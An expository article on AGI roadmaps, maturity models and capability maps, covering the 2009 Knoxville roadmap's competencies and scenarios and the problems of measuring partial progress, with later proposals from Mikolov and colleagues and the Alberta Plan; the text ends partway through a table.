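# Roadmaps and maturity models for artificial general intelligence, and why maps of capabilities grow longer without growing clearer

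## What roadmaps, maturity models and capability maps are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Researchers, AI companies and public bodies have tried for years to chart progress toward it, using a few basic forms. A roadmap is a plan or forecast that sets milestones between a starting point and a goal. A milestone is a task or achievement whose completion people take as a sign of progress. A maturity model is a scale of named stages, or levels, from rudimentary to fully developed, with criteria for each. A capability map is a structured list of the abilities a system would need, usually a tree of broad areas and narrower abilities. Each item in the map, at any depth, is an entry.

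Many published schemes mix these forms, all of which come from older fields (chip-making, software contracting, spaceflight and the psychology of intelligence). In those fields, they relied on conditions that may not hold for AGI.

### Where the term came from, and what it covers

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that self-replicating factories and automated arms production could set off a new arms race. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and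 planning a battle. Under this definition, the systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

The term spread through a book instead. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalls that he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection "in 2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the date as 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel never loved the name. He objects that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system handles some problems better than others, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence"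 means.

Both weak spots appear in attempts to define AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This limits the tasks to paid work, so artistic creativity and emotional intelligence count only insofar as they earn money, and it raises the standard from matching people to outperforming them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's and proposes five tests, including understanding a novel, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and working as a competent cook in any kitchen.

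The kitchen test requires a robot body, but Legg's definition does not. OpenAI's definition is unclear on this point. Much valuable work is physical, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research in 2021 and infer that it did not mean to include physical work. They require a system to be able to learn new tasks, but treat physical ability as optional, though it makes a system more general.

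Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots were AGIs because they could discuss and do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied, about the same chatbots, that breadth is not enough when a system can do mathematics but not reliably. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the wider problem an illusion of consensus, in which people believe they share a goal because they use the same word. They worry that a vague goal leads to experiments whose hypotheses no result could refute, though they do not think a concept is bad just because it is contested, as privacy and fairness are.

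### Roadmaps

Engineering organisations invented the technology roadmap. The classic account is a 1987 article about its use at Motorola. According to Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, the company's first published roadmap covered car radios and looked ten years ahead. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping* (2020), traced the practice back to NASA in the early 1960s. A 1963 NASA chart, which its presenters described as a coarse roadmap of space missions, has columns for Earth orbit, the Moon and the planets. Each column runs from unmanned probes at the top to operational manned flights at the bottom.

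A working group of European industrial research managers, who compared the practice of about 27 companies in the 1990s, regarded time as the main parameter of a roadmap. They noted that planners can work forwards from a technology, asking what it might make possible, or backwards from a fixed target, looking for ways to reach it. A roadmap to AGI mostly works backwards, so any uncertainty about the target makes the roadmap uncertain too.

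The semiconductor industry based its roadmaps on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Planners asked what the industry would have to develop over the next fifteen years for the doubling to continue. The work began in 1991, when a government-sponsored workshop brought together ninety people to plan how American chip-makers could lead the world by 2000. The Semiconductor Industry Association took over in 1992, with 178 participants in eleven working groups, and looked five generations of technology ahead. An international edition followed in 1999, and a new one came out every two years until 2015.

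That gave everyone a dated forecast of a physical quantity. An equipment supplier could work out what its customers would need in six years and start building it, which probably helped the forecast come true. AGI has no agreed counterpart to the transistor count, and there may be many routes to it. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that the organisers of a 2009 workshop on an AGI roadmap had hoped for something like a road but found something more like a mountain range, where it was hard to tell from the bottom which way up was easiest.

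### Staged scales

The best-known maturity model began as a way for the US government to judge the firms that wrote its software. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University started work on it in 1986, adapting a quality-management grid that the management writer Philip Crosby had published in 1979. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, set out five levels:

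1. Initial: the organisation improvises, and success depends on heroic individuals.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost and schedule well enough to repeat earlier successes.
3. Defined: all projects work from one documented standard process.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and its products.
5. Optimizing: it uses those measurements to keep improving the process.

Each level above the first has its own "key process areas", such as project planning at level 2 and peer reviews at level 3. There are eighteen in all, and each has goals. To reach a level, an organisation must meet every goal in all of that level's areas, so strong peer reviews do not make up for poor planning. Trained teams can check this because a process produces plans and records. Customers used the results to choose between contractors.

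The levels are also meant to be reached in order. A firm that writes a standard engineering process before it can manage a project will usually abandon that process when the schedule slips, and comparing measurements across projects is of little use when each project works in its own way. Organisations can borrow practices from higher levels, but Paulk and colleagues call skipping a level counterproductive.

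Even in the field it was built for, the model had weaknesses. Hardly any organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 in 1993, so its developers described those levels partly by analogy with other industries. They also complained that users too often mistook the accompanying questionnaire for the model.

NASA's technology readiness levels rate a piece of hardware or software, not an organisation. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, and the agency moved to nine levels in the 1990s. In Mankins's *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995), most levels specify what to test and where to test it. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory. At level 5 they work in realistic surroundings. For example, engineers might build a new solar-cell material into an actual array and run it in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. At level 7 engineers test a prototype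 in space, and at level 9 the finished system has worked on a real mission. Each rating applies to one technology in one use, so nobody has to decide how ready a technology is in general. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, a proposed major improvement to a proven fuel cell starts at level 1, while the old design stays at 9.

The standards body SAE International publishes levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5 and describe how a person and a car divide the driving, not how well either of them drives. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. At level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions, but the person must take over when the car requests it. A level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its conditions, and a level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a human driver could. Morris and colleagues took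 the scale as a precedent for their own Levels of AGI, arguing that it had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress. But the SAE scale covers only one task, while a level of general intelligence has to sum up performance on a huge number of tasks.

### Lists of abilities, and what a test result means

Psychologists have sorted human abilities for more than a century. They usually give many tests to the same people, see which scores rise and fall together, and infer an ability behind each cluster. People who do well on one mental test tend to do somewhat better on nearly all the others, so psychologists also infer a common factor, called g or general intelligence. The result is a tree, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or memory below it, and narrow ones below those. Goertzel counts the echo of g as one of the strengths of the name AGI.

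This works because the scores come from people, who vary in fairly regular ways, so a few tests can stand in for many. The inference is less reliable for machines, because a program may do very well on one test and badly on another in the same cluster.

Burnell and colleagues used a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, to list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack.

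A comparison with people also needs a reference population, the group whose performance counts as human level. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Morris and colleagues compare a system on each task with adults who already have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of population can greatly change how a system ranks. A program that translates Japanese badly still outperforms most adults, who cannot translate it at all, but ranks near the bottom among translators.

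Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A test can lack it because it fails to isolate the ability, or because the system has already seen the answers in training. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures searching instead if the system can search the internet. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a related doubt about tests of "language understanding", and about researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". A test shown to work on people may not work on a machine, which may reach the right answer in a different way.

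### A map with three entries

Suppose someone draws up a map that lists reading, planning and learning a new skill. So far they have claimed only that these abilities matter, without saying what order they come in, how well a system must perform each one, or what they add up to.

Ordering the entries adds a claim about the world. If a roadmap puts reading before planning and planning before learning, then a system that learns new skills quickly but cannot plan is evidence against that order, but not against the list itself.

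Measurement needs a test for each entry and a reference population, say a thousand adults. The figures below are the percentages of those adults that each of two imaginary systems outperforms.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 99 | 55 |
| Planning | 60 | 55 |
| Learning a new skill | 20 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 55 |
| Minimum | 20 | 55 |

A has a jagged, or uneven, profile. Whether it is ahead of B depends on the aggregation rule, which turns results on many entries into one score or level. A is ahead if the rule takes the average, but B is far ahead if it takes the minimum, which is similar to the software model's requirement that every goal be met.

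Dividing scores into levels requires further choices. If level 1 starts at 50 and a system must reach that threshold on every entry, B is at level 1 and A is not. If two of the three entries are enough, both are at level 1. If the threshold then rises to 60 under the same two-out-of-three rule, A stays at level 1 and B drops out, although neither system has changed. And if A's developers had trained it on the puzzles used in the planning test, its score of 60 would be weak evidence of planning ability, whichever rule was used.

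Existing schemes differ in these choices. Levels of AGI requires a given level of performance on "most" tasks, the AGI Score that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 adds results up into a percentage, and Burnell and colleagues prefer to show the whole profile.

### Who uses them

Research planners were the first to use roadmaps. Gruetzemacher and Paradice write that a good AGI roadmap could help them allocate resources, identify dead ends, compare alternative routes and introduce young researchers to the field. People have always used roadmaps to persuade as well. Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola when it took up the practice, praised roadmaps because they "attract resources from business and government", in a passage that Kerr and Phaal quote. Forecasters like milestones because events can settle a question such as "When will a system write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines?", while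 "When will AGI arrive?" can't be settled until somebody chooses a definition.

Policymakers want to know what would warn them of a shift toward more general and autonomous AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where two members of the US Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed possible signs with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, as well as what the government could usefully do in any case. A research planner can work from a profile that shows uneven capabilities, but a policy trigger needs a threshold, which requires a rule for combining results across those capabilities.

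Companies also need one when they announce that they have reached AGI, or promise something if they do. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*, an extract from an October 2025 news article, describes what happens if OpenAI reaches AGI as the crux of the company's agreement with Microsoft.

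## How the first shared AGI roadmap was built

The workshop that produced the mountain-range comparison took place over a weekend in October 2009 at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. Goertzel organised it with Itamar Arel, a researcher at the university. Twelve researchers from IBM, several universities and a few small ventures later wrote up the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They argued that, technical difficulties aside, the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results held the field back most. They wrote that there were nearly as many designs for an AGI as there were researchers.

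One of the twelve, J. Storrs Hall, described the meeting a few days later in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, published by the Foresight Institute. He thought the main problem was that "we don't really know how intelligence works", so nobody could say which pieces were essential. The group therefore began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no "narrow AI", a program built for one kind of job, could. Their standard example of narrow AI was Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else unless people reprogrammed it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, was an obvious candidate, but critics thought the bar too high and disliked that it rewards fooling a judge.

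The group had trouble drawing a roadmap because rival projects started from different places and their members disagreed about the destination. So the group decided to map the landscape first and add milestones afterwards, leaving open the route between them.

### The goal: Nilsson's employment test

They turned to Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, for the roadmap's goal. In 2005 he had proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Hall quoted the proposal at length in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, including Nilsson's sample of 22 job titles, among them roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

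Nilsson's test, which requires AI to be able to do all the jobs humans do, sets a very high bar. *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks it as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student" test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too. But no single human does them all, so the test compares one kind of machine with a whole workforce, which is a more ambitious reading of "human level" than a comparison with a typical adult.

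Nilsson also saw that engineers could raise the fraction of automated jobs by building a separate program for each one. He argued instead for general-purpose, "educable" systems that start with a limited set of built-in abilities and learn the jobs. Adams and colleagues adopted this preference along with the goal, but the fraction doesn't distinguish one system that does a hundred jobs from a hundred systems that do one each.

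A pragmatic goal was the best the group could agree on. They considered a more exact one, based on a mathematical definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It scores a system by the average reward it would earn across all possible environments of a certain kind, giving more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. Adams and colleagues found this useful, but it leaves out the "human-level" part. People are good at coping with the kind of environment in which human intelligence develops, and nobody had formally described that class of environments. The group also thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure.

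### Requirements for the test and for the machine

Adams and colleagues next added two lists, with small changes, from Laird and Wray's *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010). A cognitive architecture is a design for the fixed machinery of a mind, such as its memories and learning mechanisms. Laird and Wray began with eight characteristics of the agent, its tasks and its surroundings, and derived twelve requirements for the architecture from them.

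The characteristics describe the conditions a good test should create:

- C1: the environment is complex, and its many objects interact and have internal structure.
- C2: the environment changes and is open, so the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events.
- C3: patterns that matter for the task occur on both short and long time scales.
- C4: other agents affect how well it does.
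- C5: tasks can be complex, varied and new.
- C6: the agent interacts with its tasks and environment in complex but limited ways.
- C7: the agent has limited computing resources.
- C8: the agent exists continuously over a long period.

The requirements concern the machine, which must take on new tasks without reprogramming (R0) and work with symbols (R1). Seven requirements cover knowledge it must be able to represent and use: knowledge tied to a particular sense (R2), large and diverse bodies of knowledge (R3), knowledge at different levels of generality (R4), "diverse levels of knowledge" (R5, which is hard to tell apart from R4), beliefs that do not depend on its current perceptions (R6), layered knowledge for controlling its actions (R7), and knowledge about its own thinking (R8). It must also be able to deliberate with or without a limit (R9), learn in many different ways (R10), and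 learn bit by bit while running (R11).

R11 follows roughly from C8 and C5, since an agent that lives a long time and keeps meeting new tasks should learn as it goes. The roadmap group also changed R0. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks, but the group wanted to allow a system that changes its own structure dramatically as it grows, provided that no programmer makes the changes.

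The two lists are not equally neutral. A tester can check from the outside whether a system copes with a new task, but checking whether it works with symbols requires looking inside and deciding what counts as a symbol. R1 fits the logic-based tradition in AI much better than it fits neural networks, although the group wanted the roadmap to include both.

Laird and Wray had hypothesized that their requirements were necessary for human-level intelligence but probably not yet sufficient. Adams and colleagues claimed less. When they introduced the lists, they granted that each research school could probably have produced a slightly different one, and in their closing pages they wrote that the criteria were most likely neither necessary nor sufficient. If so, a system that fails R7 might still be an AGI, and a system that meets all twelve requirements might not be. Researchers can use the lists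 to help decide what a test should contain, but not to settle a dispute about whether a system has passed.

### A landscape drawn from child psychology

Without an agreed starting point for machines, the group borrowed one from people and followed human development from birth to adulthood. The landscape is a chart with two axes. The vertical one shows the four stages of childhood described by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget:

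1. Sensorimotor (birth to 2 years): the infant learns to perceive, reach, crawl and search for hidden objects.
2. Preoperational (2 to 6): the child can represent experiences in memory, drawing and language, but cannot yet coordinate them logically.
3. Concrete operational (6 to adolescence): the child reasons about classes, numbers and relations.
4. Formal operational (from adolescence): the young person can reason deductively and think about hypothetical events.

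The horizontal axis comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the role of other people and culture. It starts with internalisation, in which speaking aloud turns into silent thought. It then passes through the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a child can do with help but not yet alone, and ends with "tools of intellectual adaptation", such as the books and calculators that a culture passes on to its children. Full human-level intelligence lies at the far end of both axes, and human development moves diagonally toward it.

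Psychologists often treat the two theories as rivals. Adams and colleagues thought them complementary, since Piaget looked at the individual child and Vygotsky at the same child among other people. That is reasonable as psychology, but the theories make an odd pair of axes. Moving up the vertical axis has a clear meaning because Piaget's stages come with ages. Vygotsky's three ideas, on the horizontal axis, are not stages in the same way. A two-year-old and a graduate student can both do more with a good teacher than without one, and it is not obvious what a system gains by moving from the middle of that axis to the right.

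A bigger problem is that machines need not develop abilities in the order children do. Deep Blue played better chess than any adult but could not pick up a chess piece, so it has no natural position on this landscape.

### The 14 areas of competency

To generate tests, the group also drew up a list of human abilities, which they called competencies. The list has 14 areas and 73 subareas.

| Area | Subareas | Number |
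|---|---|---|
| Perception | sight, smell, touch, taste, hearing, combining senses, sensing one's own body | 7 |
| Actuation | physical skills, using tools, navigation, controlling body position | 4 |
| Memory | working, episodic (events), implicit, semantic (facts), procedural (skills) | 5 |
| Learning | by imitation, by reinforcement, through dialogue, from media, by experiment | 5 |
| Reasoning | induction, deduction, abduction (inferring a likely explanation), physical, causal, by association | 6 |
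| Planning | tactical, strategic, physical, social | 4 |
| Attention | visual, auditory, social, behavioural | 4 |
| Motivation | creating subgoals, motivation from feelings, delaying gratification, altruism | 4 |
| Emotion | perceiving, expressing, controlling and understanding it; sympathy, empathy | 6 |
| Modelling self and other | awareness of self, awareness of others, relationships, self-control, theory of mind, sympathy, empathy | 7 |
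| Social interaction | communication, appropriateness, social inference, cooperation, competition, relationships | 6 |
| Communication | gestures, speech, music, pictures, diagrams, acquiring language, combining channels | 7 |
| Quantitative | counting things seen, small-number arithmetic, comparing quantities, measuring with simple tools | 4 |
| Building and creation | constructing objects, forming new concepts, verbal invention, social organisation | 4 |

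Sympathy, empathy and relationships each appear in two areas, and communication is both an area and a subarea of social interaction. The subareas also differ greatly in size. Deduction covers a large part of mathematics, while measuring with simple tools might mean using a ruler. Weighting every subarea equally therefore counts simple measurement as much as deduction.

Adams and colleagues called the list "evocative" and intuitive, and thought a precise one was beyond the science of the time. They recommended going through a wide range of abilities before writing tests, because otherwise researchers tend to pick a convenient environment and test only what it allows. The list serves that purpose well enough, even with its duplicates. It is much less suited to checking whether a system is finished, partly because it describes people and not the goal. For example, a machine could probably do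 most of the jobs in Nilsson's sample without a sense of smell.

### The scenarios

A competency becomes testable once somebody decides where the system must show it. The group called this a scenario, meaning a set of tasks in a particular environment, together with assumptions about how the system interacts with that environment. They gave the example of a self-driving car competition that moved from a desert course to city streets. Competitors could reuse much of their technology but had to rethink the tasks considerably.

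The count of scenarios is slightly puzzling. Adams and colleagues wrote of seven, but they described six under separate headings. The seventh may be Nilsson's employment test, which takes the place of full human-level intelligence on the finished chart, or they may have counted the preschool's two versions separately. Four of the six are forms of schooling or of a child's understanding:

- In preschool learning, a robot or a virtual agent plays with blocks and balls, talks with people and acts out roles. Testers can adapt the many existing tests of young children's intelligence.
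- In reading comprehension, the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the same assessments as the pupils. It eventually has to criticise a text as well as understand it.
- In story or scene comprehension, it turns a story into another form, such as a film sequence, or watches a film and retells it in words.
- In school learning, it joins a real high-school class as an avatar on a big screen. It has to make academic progress and also get along with its classmates.

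In the high-school scenario, the system receives everything as symbols, so it does not need to see or hear. If software could not yet convert the classroom into symbols, hidden staff would do so without the students knowing. The group called this "finessing" the lower-level abilities. It let people working on reasoning make progress without waiting for people working on vision, but passing would have been no evidence that a system could perceive.

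**General video-game learning** tests whether a system can learn many games, including ones its developers have never heard of. The system receives the picture and sound a human player would get and acts through an ordinary controller, with no access to the game's code. It receives the game's score as a kind of pleasure or pain. Testers record how well it does against a built-in opponent or story line and how long it takes to learn. The games could range from ones simpler than *Pong*, where weak systems could start, to three-dimensional adventures such as *Tomb Raider*. Many games reward planning, so a system must work out which earlier moves led to a later success. The group imagined a community of researchers who would create the tests, often with the games' makers, and publish the results online.

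This is a test of learning because the games are kept secret. Developers who knew them in advance could prepare for each one. Adams and colleagues did not specify a pass mark or how many games would be enough.

**The Wozniak test** comes from a *PC World* interview, which MIRI dates to July 2007, in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Hall turned the remark into a procedure. A robot stands at the door of a typical home whose occupant has agreed to take part but has no special knowledge of AI. It rings or knocks, explains itself, and waits to be invited in. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and will sometimes have to, but nobody may help it physically.

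Each part of this task was already a research problem in 2009: recognising objects, following a pointing finger, understanding speech, and pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. Hall thought combining them was the most demanding part, because the robot has to work out what needs doing without anyone setting up the problem for it. He guessed that a ten-year-old who had practised for a week in different homes could pass almost anywhere.

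Hall's argument for the coffee test in the Foresight Institute report was economic. Engineers could write code by hand for most of the necessary skills, but it would be far cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. He reasoned that the only affordable way to pass honestly would be to build a robot that learns household chores in general. Adams and colleagues went further and called the test extremely difficult to cheat. In 2009 Hall had called it a *pons asinorum*, a first real hurdle for beginners, but by 2012 they were presenting it as the equivalent of a Turing test for robots with bodies. The economic argument is clever, but it depends on the relative prices of two kinds of engineering, which change over time.

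### From a scenario to a task

Adams and colleagues illustrated the last step with ten examples, each linking a scenario to an area, a subarea and a task. In one, the scenario is the virtual preschool, the area is modelling self and other, and the subarea is theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. In the task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. Sam comes back, and Ben asks him where the ball is. The tester then asks the system where Sam thinks the ball is.

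The right answer is the red box, because Sam did not see the move. A system that only tracks the ball will answer blue. But a programmer who knew the story in advance could pass the test with a rule that always names the first box, without modelling anyone's beliefs. That rule begins to fail if Sam sometimes watches through the window, or if Ben sometimes tells him about the move. Adams and colleagues preferred fairly broad families of tasks for this sort of reason.

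The ten examples cover ten of the 73 subareas, in seven of the 14 areas. None comes from video games or has a numerical pass mark. The group left it to later work to produce a substantial list of tasks, with a measure for each.

They also wrote that a scenario can serve as an approximate test of AGI only if its tasks together cover all the competency areas. Some of their own scenarios could hardly meet this condition. Reading comprehension, for example, does not require a body, so it is hard to see how it could cover actuation. A scenario that fails the condition can still be a useful milestone, but passing it is little evidence of the abilities it leaves out.

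The group also named several areas that the chart left blank: appreciating and making art, structured social activity such as negotiation and leadership, and demanding combinations of skills, such as those needed for a complex rescue or a shopping trip. They invited readers to propose more scenarios, so they intended the map to grow from the start.

### Why they did not order the competencies

After some discussion, the group decided not to put the abilities on the list in order, although some look more elementary than others and both Piaget and Vygotsky had views about which come first in children. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning tended to start with perception and movement and add language and reasoning later, while those who worked with logic often did the reverse. Any official order would have implied that one camp was ahead and the other was working backwards,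 and the group needed both to cooperate. For the same reason, they were wary of turning the roadmap into a competition, since its organisers would have to decide which tasks came first or counted most.

The disagreement extended beyond Knoxville to the AGI experts surveyed in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), who disagreed strongly about the order of key milestones.

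Leaving the order open was probably the honest choice, but it made the roadmap much less useful. A planner can't tell from an unordered list what to work on next, and no discovery can prove the order wrong when none is given. The landscape still implies some order, because it arranges the scenarios by the level of human development they require. The group avoided claiming that a machine must master preschool before high school, but readers of the chart will naturally infer it.

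### The "big switch statement"

Adams and colleagues acknowledged a risk in testing for AGI with a long list of tasks. Somebody could write a specialised program for each task, add a switch statement (code that checks which of several cases applies and runs the matching program), and pass the whole list. Such a bundle might have an excellent program for each of the 73 subareas and still be unable to do a task outside them.

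They replied that they did not rule out human intelligence being something like a big switch statement, as some people believe, but did not want to encourage research in that direction. They also pointed out that many of the competencies involve learning and generalisation, so even a switch that handled them would be choosing between programs that could each learn a great deal.

That second point has some force, but it depends on how testers write the tasks. Learning is one of the 14 areas, with five subareas, and a few items elsewhere, such as acquiring language and forming new concepts, clearly involve it too. Most of the rest, from deduction to navigation, are things a system could do without learning anything during the test. The group's advice on choosing tests offers better protection. They recommended a few dozen closely related and fairly broad tasks, in an environment that the developers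 cannot know in advance, such as any preschool or any textbook rather than a particular one. A programmer can write a specialised program for each item on a published list, but writing one for every textbook is much harder. This makes results harder to compare, because two systems may not face equally difficult textbooks. The group admitted that their challenge was much less well specified than a chess match.

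### Why partial progress was so hard to measure

According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who drew on Goertzel's later books, one difficulty for the organisers was that participants would not agree on a common direction, and each promoted a roadmap that suited their own AGI design. Goertzel also had a design, called OpenCog. In *From here to AGI*, he and Yu proposed a separate roadmap that starts from partly built cognitive architectures and develops several applications at once.

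In June 2011, while the shared roadmap was awaiting publication, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) offered a more theoretical explanation in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They observed that researchers broadly accepted several tests for the finished product but could not agree on how to tell whether they were halfway there. For every intermediate test, some researchers were sure that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others were sure that a narrow program could. The paper's examples included story understanding, the elementary-school reading curriculum, learning arbitrary video games and the coffee test. Most of the roadmap's milestones were therefore already in dispute, including the one that Goertzel and his eleven co-authors would call extremely difficult to cheat.

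Their explanation starts from a deliberately simple example, in which a human-level mind needs ten components that work closely together. With only eight it is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. Goertzel and Wigmore called this dependence cognitive synergy. They added a stronger assumption, that for any particular task some much simpler specialised program does better than the six-component system. They thought this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, which matched their experience with OpenCog. If both assumptions hold, a narrow program will beat a half-built AGI on every intermediate test, and researchers who rely on the results will favour the wrong system.

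This would undermine the roadmap's suggestion that good results in 25, 50 or 90 per cent of the competency areas would justify increasingly strong claims of progress. A team with six of the ten components might score close to zero, and one with many specialised programs might appear to be most of the way to general intelligence.

The argument is also rather convenient for anyone whose system does not yet do much. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that a lack of impressive intermediate results need not mean a project is on the wrong path. That is true if they are right about synergy, but it would be just as reassuring to people whose project was failing. They acknowledged that they had proved nothing, insisted that they were not trying to avoid tests, and promised to celebrate if anyone found a good one.

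One reader, Richard Loosemore, suggested judging a system by how it had acquired its skills, so that a coffee-making robot would count only if it had gradually learned to make coffee. Goertzel replied that somebody could program in the finished skill and have the machine reveal it gradually. On a mailing list, others proposed combining many tests, and he answered that the ranking of systems would then depend on how the tests were weighted. In a later survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) thought it might be fairly simple to recognise a finished human-level AGI, for instance by having a robot graduate from university, but he still found measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic".

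## How milestones are put in order

The Knoxville group left its competencies unordered, but other researchers have proposed an order. Some set out a curriculum for the machine, or a building schedule for its developers, in which each stage prepares for the next. Others based their order on the human brain or drew a network of alternative paths. Any such order can be used as advice about what to work on or as a prediction of what will happen, and it may be useful as advice even if the prediction is wrong.

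### A kindergarten for machines

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni of Facebook's AI laboratory planned an education for a machine that starts with no knowledge in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015). They wanted the machine to communicate in language and learn new concepts about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge.

Its first school is a text-based computer game. A scripted program, the Teacher, sets tasks for the machine, or Learner, and gives it a reward of 1 for success and sometimes −1 for a bad move. The Learner moves around a grid that contains walls, water and objects such as apples. The lessons run roughly as follows:

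1. Copying: it repeats single characters, then words, then longer sequences.
2. Giving commands: it tells the game "I move". At first the right words earn a reward, but later the command must also work, so a Learner facing a wall gets nothing.
3. Generalising: told to pick up "an object", it has to find out that the object in front of it is a pear.
4. Following compound orders: it learns "move two times", then "find an apple", which means moving and looking until an apple appears.
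5. Asking for help: it asks the Teacher how to find the apple instead of searching at random.
6. Combining skills: it carries out whole missions, such as finding somebody who will trade two apples for a banana.
7. Entering the real world: it reads ordinary text, uses the internet and works with people.

Later tasks reuse skills from earlier ones. Finding an apple requires moving and looking, so the Learner is taught those first. Mikolov and his co-authors expected a snowball effect, in which later tasks would be more complex but need less coaching. Within each block of lessons, however, they let the Learner find its own order, because they doubted that anyone could rank tasks by difficulty in a way that held for every kind of learner. If difficulty does depend on the learner, another kind of machine might also find the blocks easier in a different order.

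Mikolov and colleagues set no pass mark for moving from one block to the next. They proposed comparing machines by how many new tasks each completed in a fixed time, including time spent learning, so that memorising answers would not help. In the competition they imagined, developers could practise in the game for a while before their machines faced unfamiliar obstacles, a new language or the rules of buying and selling. This would rank the machines but not show when any had finished. They also left open when a machine should leave the game, although they thought that meeting people before it could handle basic problems would be "pointless, and possibly even strongly misleading".

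Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), thought this was the only proposal that described how to train such a machine from beginning to end. They also noted that it made no concrete suggestions for long-term memory or for combining old skills into new ones, and the snowball effect depends on both.

### The twelve steps of the Alberta Plan

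In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) put research problems in order, so most of their milestones are algorithms. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions, observes what happens and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. They wanted agents that never stop learning, with no separate training period, and gave themselves five to ten years.

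Their main principle is to meet each difficulty early, in the simplest setting where it arises. In step 1 a program predicts a number from a list of inputs, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. After each example it corrects every weight by this rule:

change in weight = step size × error × feature

If the prediction was too low by 2, the feature is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the weight rises by their product, 0.1. An expert usually chooses one step size for all the weights. Sutton and his co-authors wanted the program to set a separate step size for each feature, large for relevant features and small for irrelevant ones, and to keep adjusting them as the right answers change. They found that even here basic questions were still open, such as how much it helps to rescale the features during learning.

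They set no numerical threshold for any step, so the last column gives the closest thing to a finishing condition that their descriptions state or imply.

| Step | Work | What would count as finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation I | Learn continually from examples, with fixed features | The program sets its own step sizes and learns more robustly than existing methods |
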